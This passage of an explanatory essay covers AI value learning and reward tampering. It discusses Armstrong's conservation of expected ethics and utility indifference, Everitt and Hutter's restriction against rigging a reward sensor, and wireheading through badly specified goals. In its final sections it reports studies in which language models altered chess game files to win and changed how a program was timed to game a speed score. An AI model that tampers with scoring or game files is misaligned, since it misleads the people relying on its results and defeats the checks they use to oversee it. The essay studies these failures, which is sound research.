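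| Values it uses to judge the result of asking | Answer it expects | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its present ones | "Cake" or "death", equally likely | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 | 1.5 |
| The ones it will have | "Cake" or "death", equally likely | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 | 1.5 |
| The ones it will have | "Cake" for certain | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent refuses to learn because its later self would act on values that it only half accepts now. In the second row, the agent solves this problem by judging by its future values. In the third row, the agent knows it will hear that cakes are good, so it avoids asking in order to keep giving some weight to the easier goal. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would want to hear this answer so much that it might make sacrifices to get someone to say it.

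Armstrong's solution applies Reflection to values. For every action the agent could take, its expected later probability that a utility function is correct must equal its present probability. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". If an agent is certain it would be told that cakes are good, it must already be certain that they are, so it will bake a cake whether or not it asks.

This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which. It expects to learn that before it acts, and a reliable source is about to tell it that whichever thing is harder to make is the good one. If it hears this, it will make one good thing instead of having an even chance of making three, so its expected utility will fall from 1.5 to 1, and it will try not to listen. Yet its probability that cakes are good is 0.5 before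 and after the message. Armstrong therefore requires the agent's expected probabilities to stay the same given any fact, such as that cakes are easy to make. He admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strict to be useful.

Armstrong also describes a simpler agent that is indifferent to changes to its utility function. Suppose it expects a utility of 5 if it keeps its present function and 8, measured by the new function, if it switches. When it switches, its program adds 5 − 8 = −3 to its total, so it expects 5 either way and has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. He shows that this agent fully pursues its old goal before the switch and its new one afterwards. It will also destroy something it is about to value if doing so brings a tiny gain now, and it may see no reason to preserve the part of its program that makes the switch.

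### Learning values from a reward that could be faked

Everitt and Hutter use a version of Armstrong's condition to keep a value learner from tampering with its reward. In their design, called value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximize that function. But they prove that, without a further restriction, the agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeker would.

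Suppose the agent can either keep a chess game level or lose it on purpose. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. Keeping the game level is worth 0 either way. The unrestricted agent loses and sets its reward sensor to 1. After a loss, a reward of 1 is possible only if losing is good, so the agent expects to conclude that losing is good and that it has done well.

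The restriction allows an action only if the reward the agent expects to observe in each resulting state agrees with its present beliefs about what that state is worth. The agent is certain that the rigged sensor will report 1 after a loss, but it thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss is worth 1, so it may not rig the sensor. If it leaves the sensor alone, losing is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so it keeps the game level. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent values any permitted action by its present beliefs about what is good. It can still learn from honest rewards, but it can't gain by choosing what it will learn from them.

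They also ran a small simulation in which agents chose among 20 states, some with distorted rewards. The reward-seeker always chose a state where the sensor reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

The proof assumes that the agent's two sets of predictions agree whenever the sensor is working properly, that at least one available action passes the test, and that the sensor becomes distorted only if the agent deliberately interferes with it. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter suggest ways to make the predictions agree, but leave open how to do this reliably in a more realistic agent.

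### When the model is wrong

All of these designs can fail if the agent misunderstands its environment. Hibbard's example is an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. He regards such failures as much simpler than wireheading, which is true of this one, but a badly chosen variable can produce behaviour that looks exactly like wireheading. If a designer wants an agent to win at chess and defines a win as a certain entry in the file that stores the result, the agent can get what it values by editing the file.

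This agent values the environment, since the file is outside it. It judges the future by its present utility function, and all its beliefs about the file are true. It doesn't value its own later beliefs, but it still won't play chess. Everitt and Hutter raise a related problem for utility functions that depend on the complete state of the world. That state includes the agent's sensors, so some of these functions assign higher utility to states in which the sensors have been tampered with. The designer has to specify which part of the world matters, which is the pointers problem again.

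### What trained models do

The designers of most current AI systems train a neural network by rewarding outputs that score well, instead of writing a utility function. The reward doesn't determine what type of agent results. As *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out, rewarding an agent for taking actions that people approve of also rewards it for creating an environment in which people approve of its actions.

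In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models often tried to win by altering the game's files. Others tried this only after the researchers told them that ordinary play wouldn't work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the research organisation METR described models that interfered with the scoring of programming tasks. For example, one model that was asked to speed up a program changed how the program was timed.

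These models need not be like someone who presses button A, because nothing in the experiments required them to acquire a false belief. A model that rewrites a timer can know that the program is as slow as before. When METR asked one of the models whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it said it wasn't.

The behaviour has several other explanations. A model might want a high score, which is a fact about the world outside it. It might have taken an instruction to win literally and thought any method was allowed. Or training might have strengthened whatever habits raised its score, without giving it any preference about the future. To find evidence of a belief-directed preference, researchers would have to separate the score from the model's later belief about the score. They could let a model choose between improving its score and altering the notes it will later use to learn how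 it did. The models in these two studies changed the game or the timer, so their choices don't show whether they cared what they would later believe about their scores.
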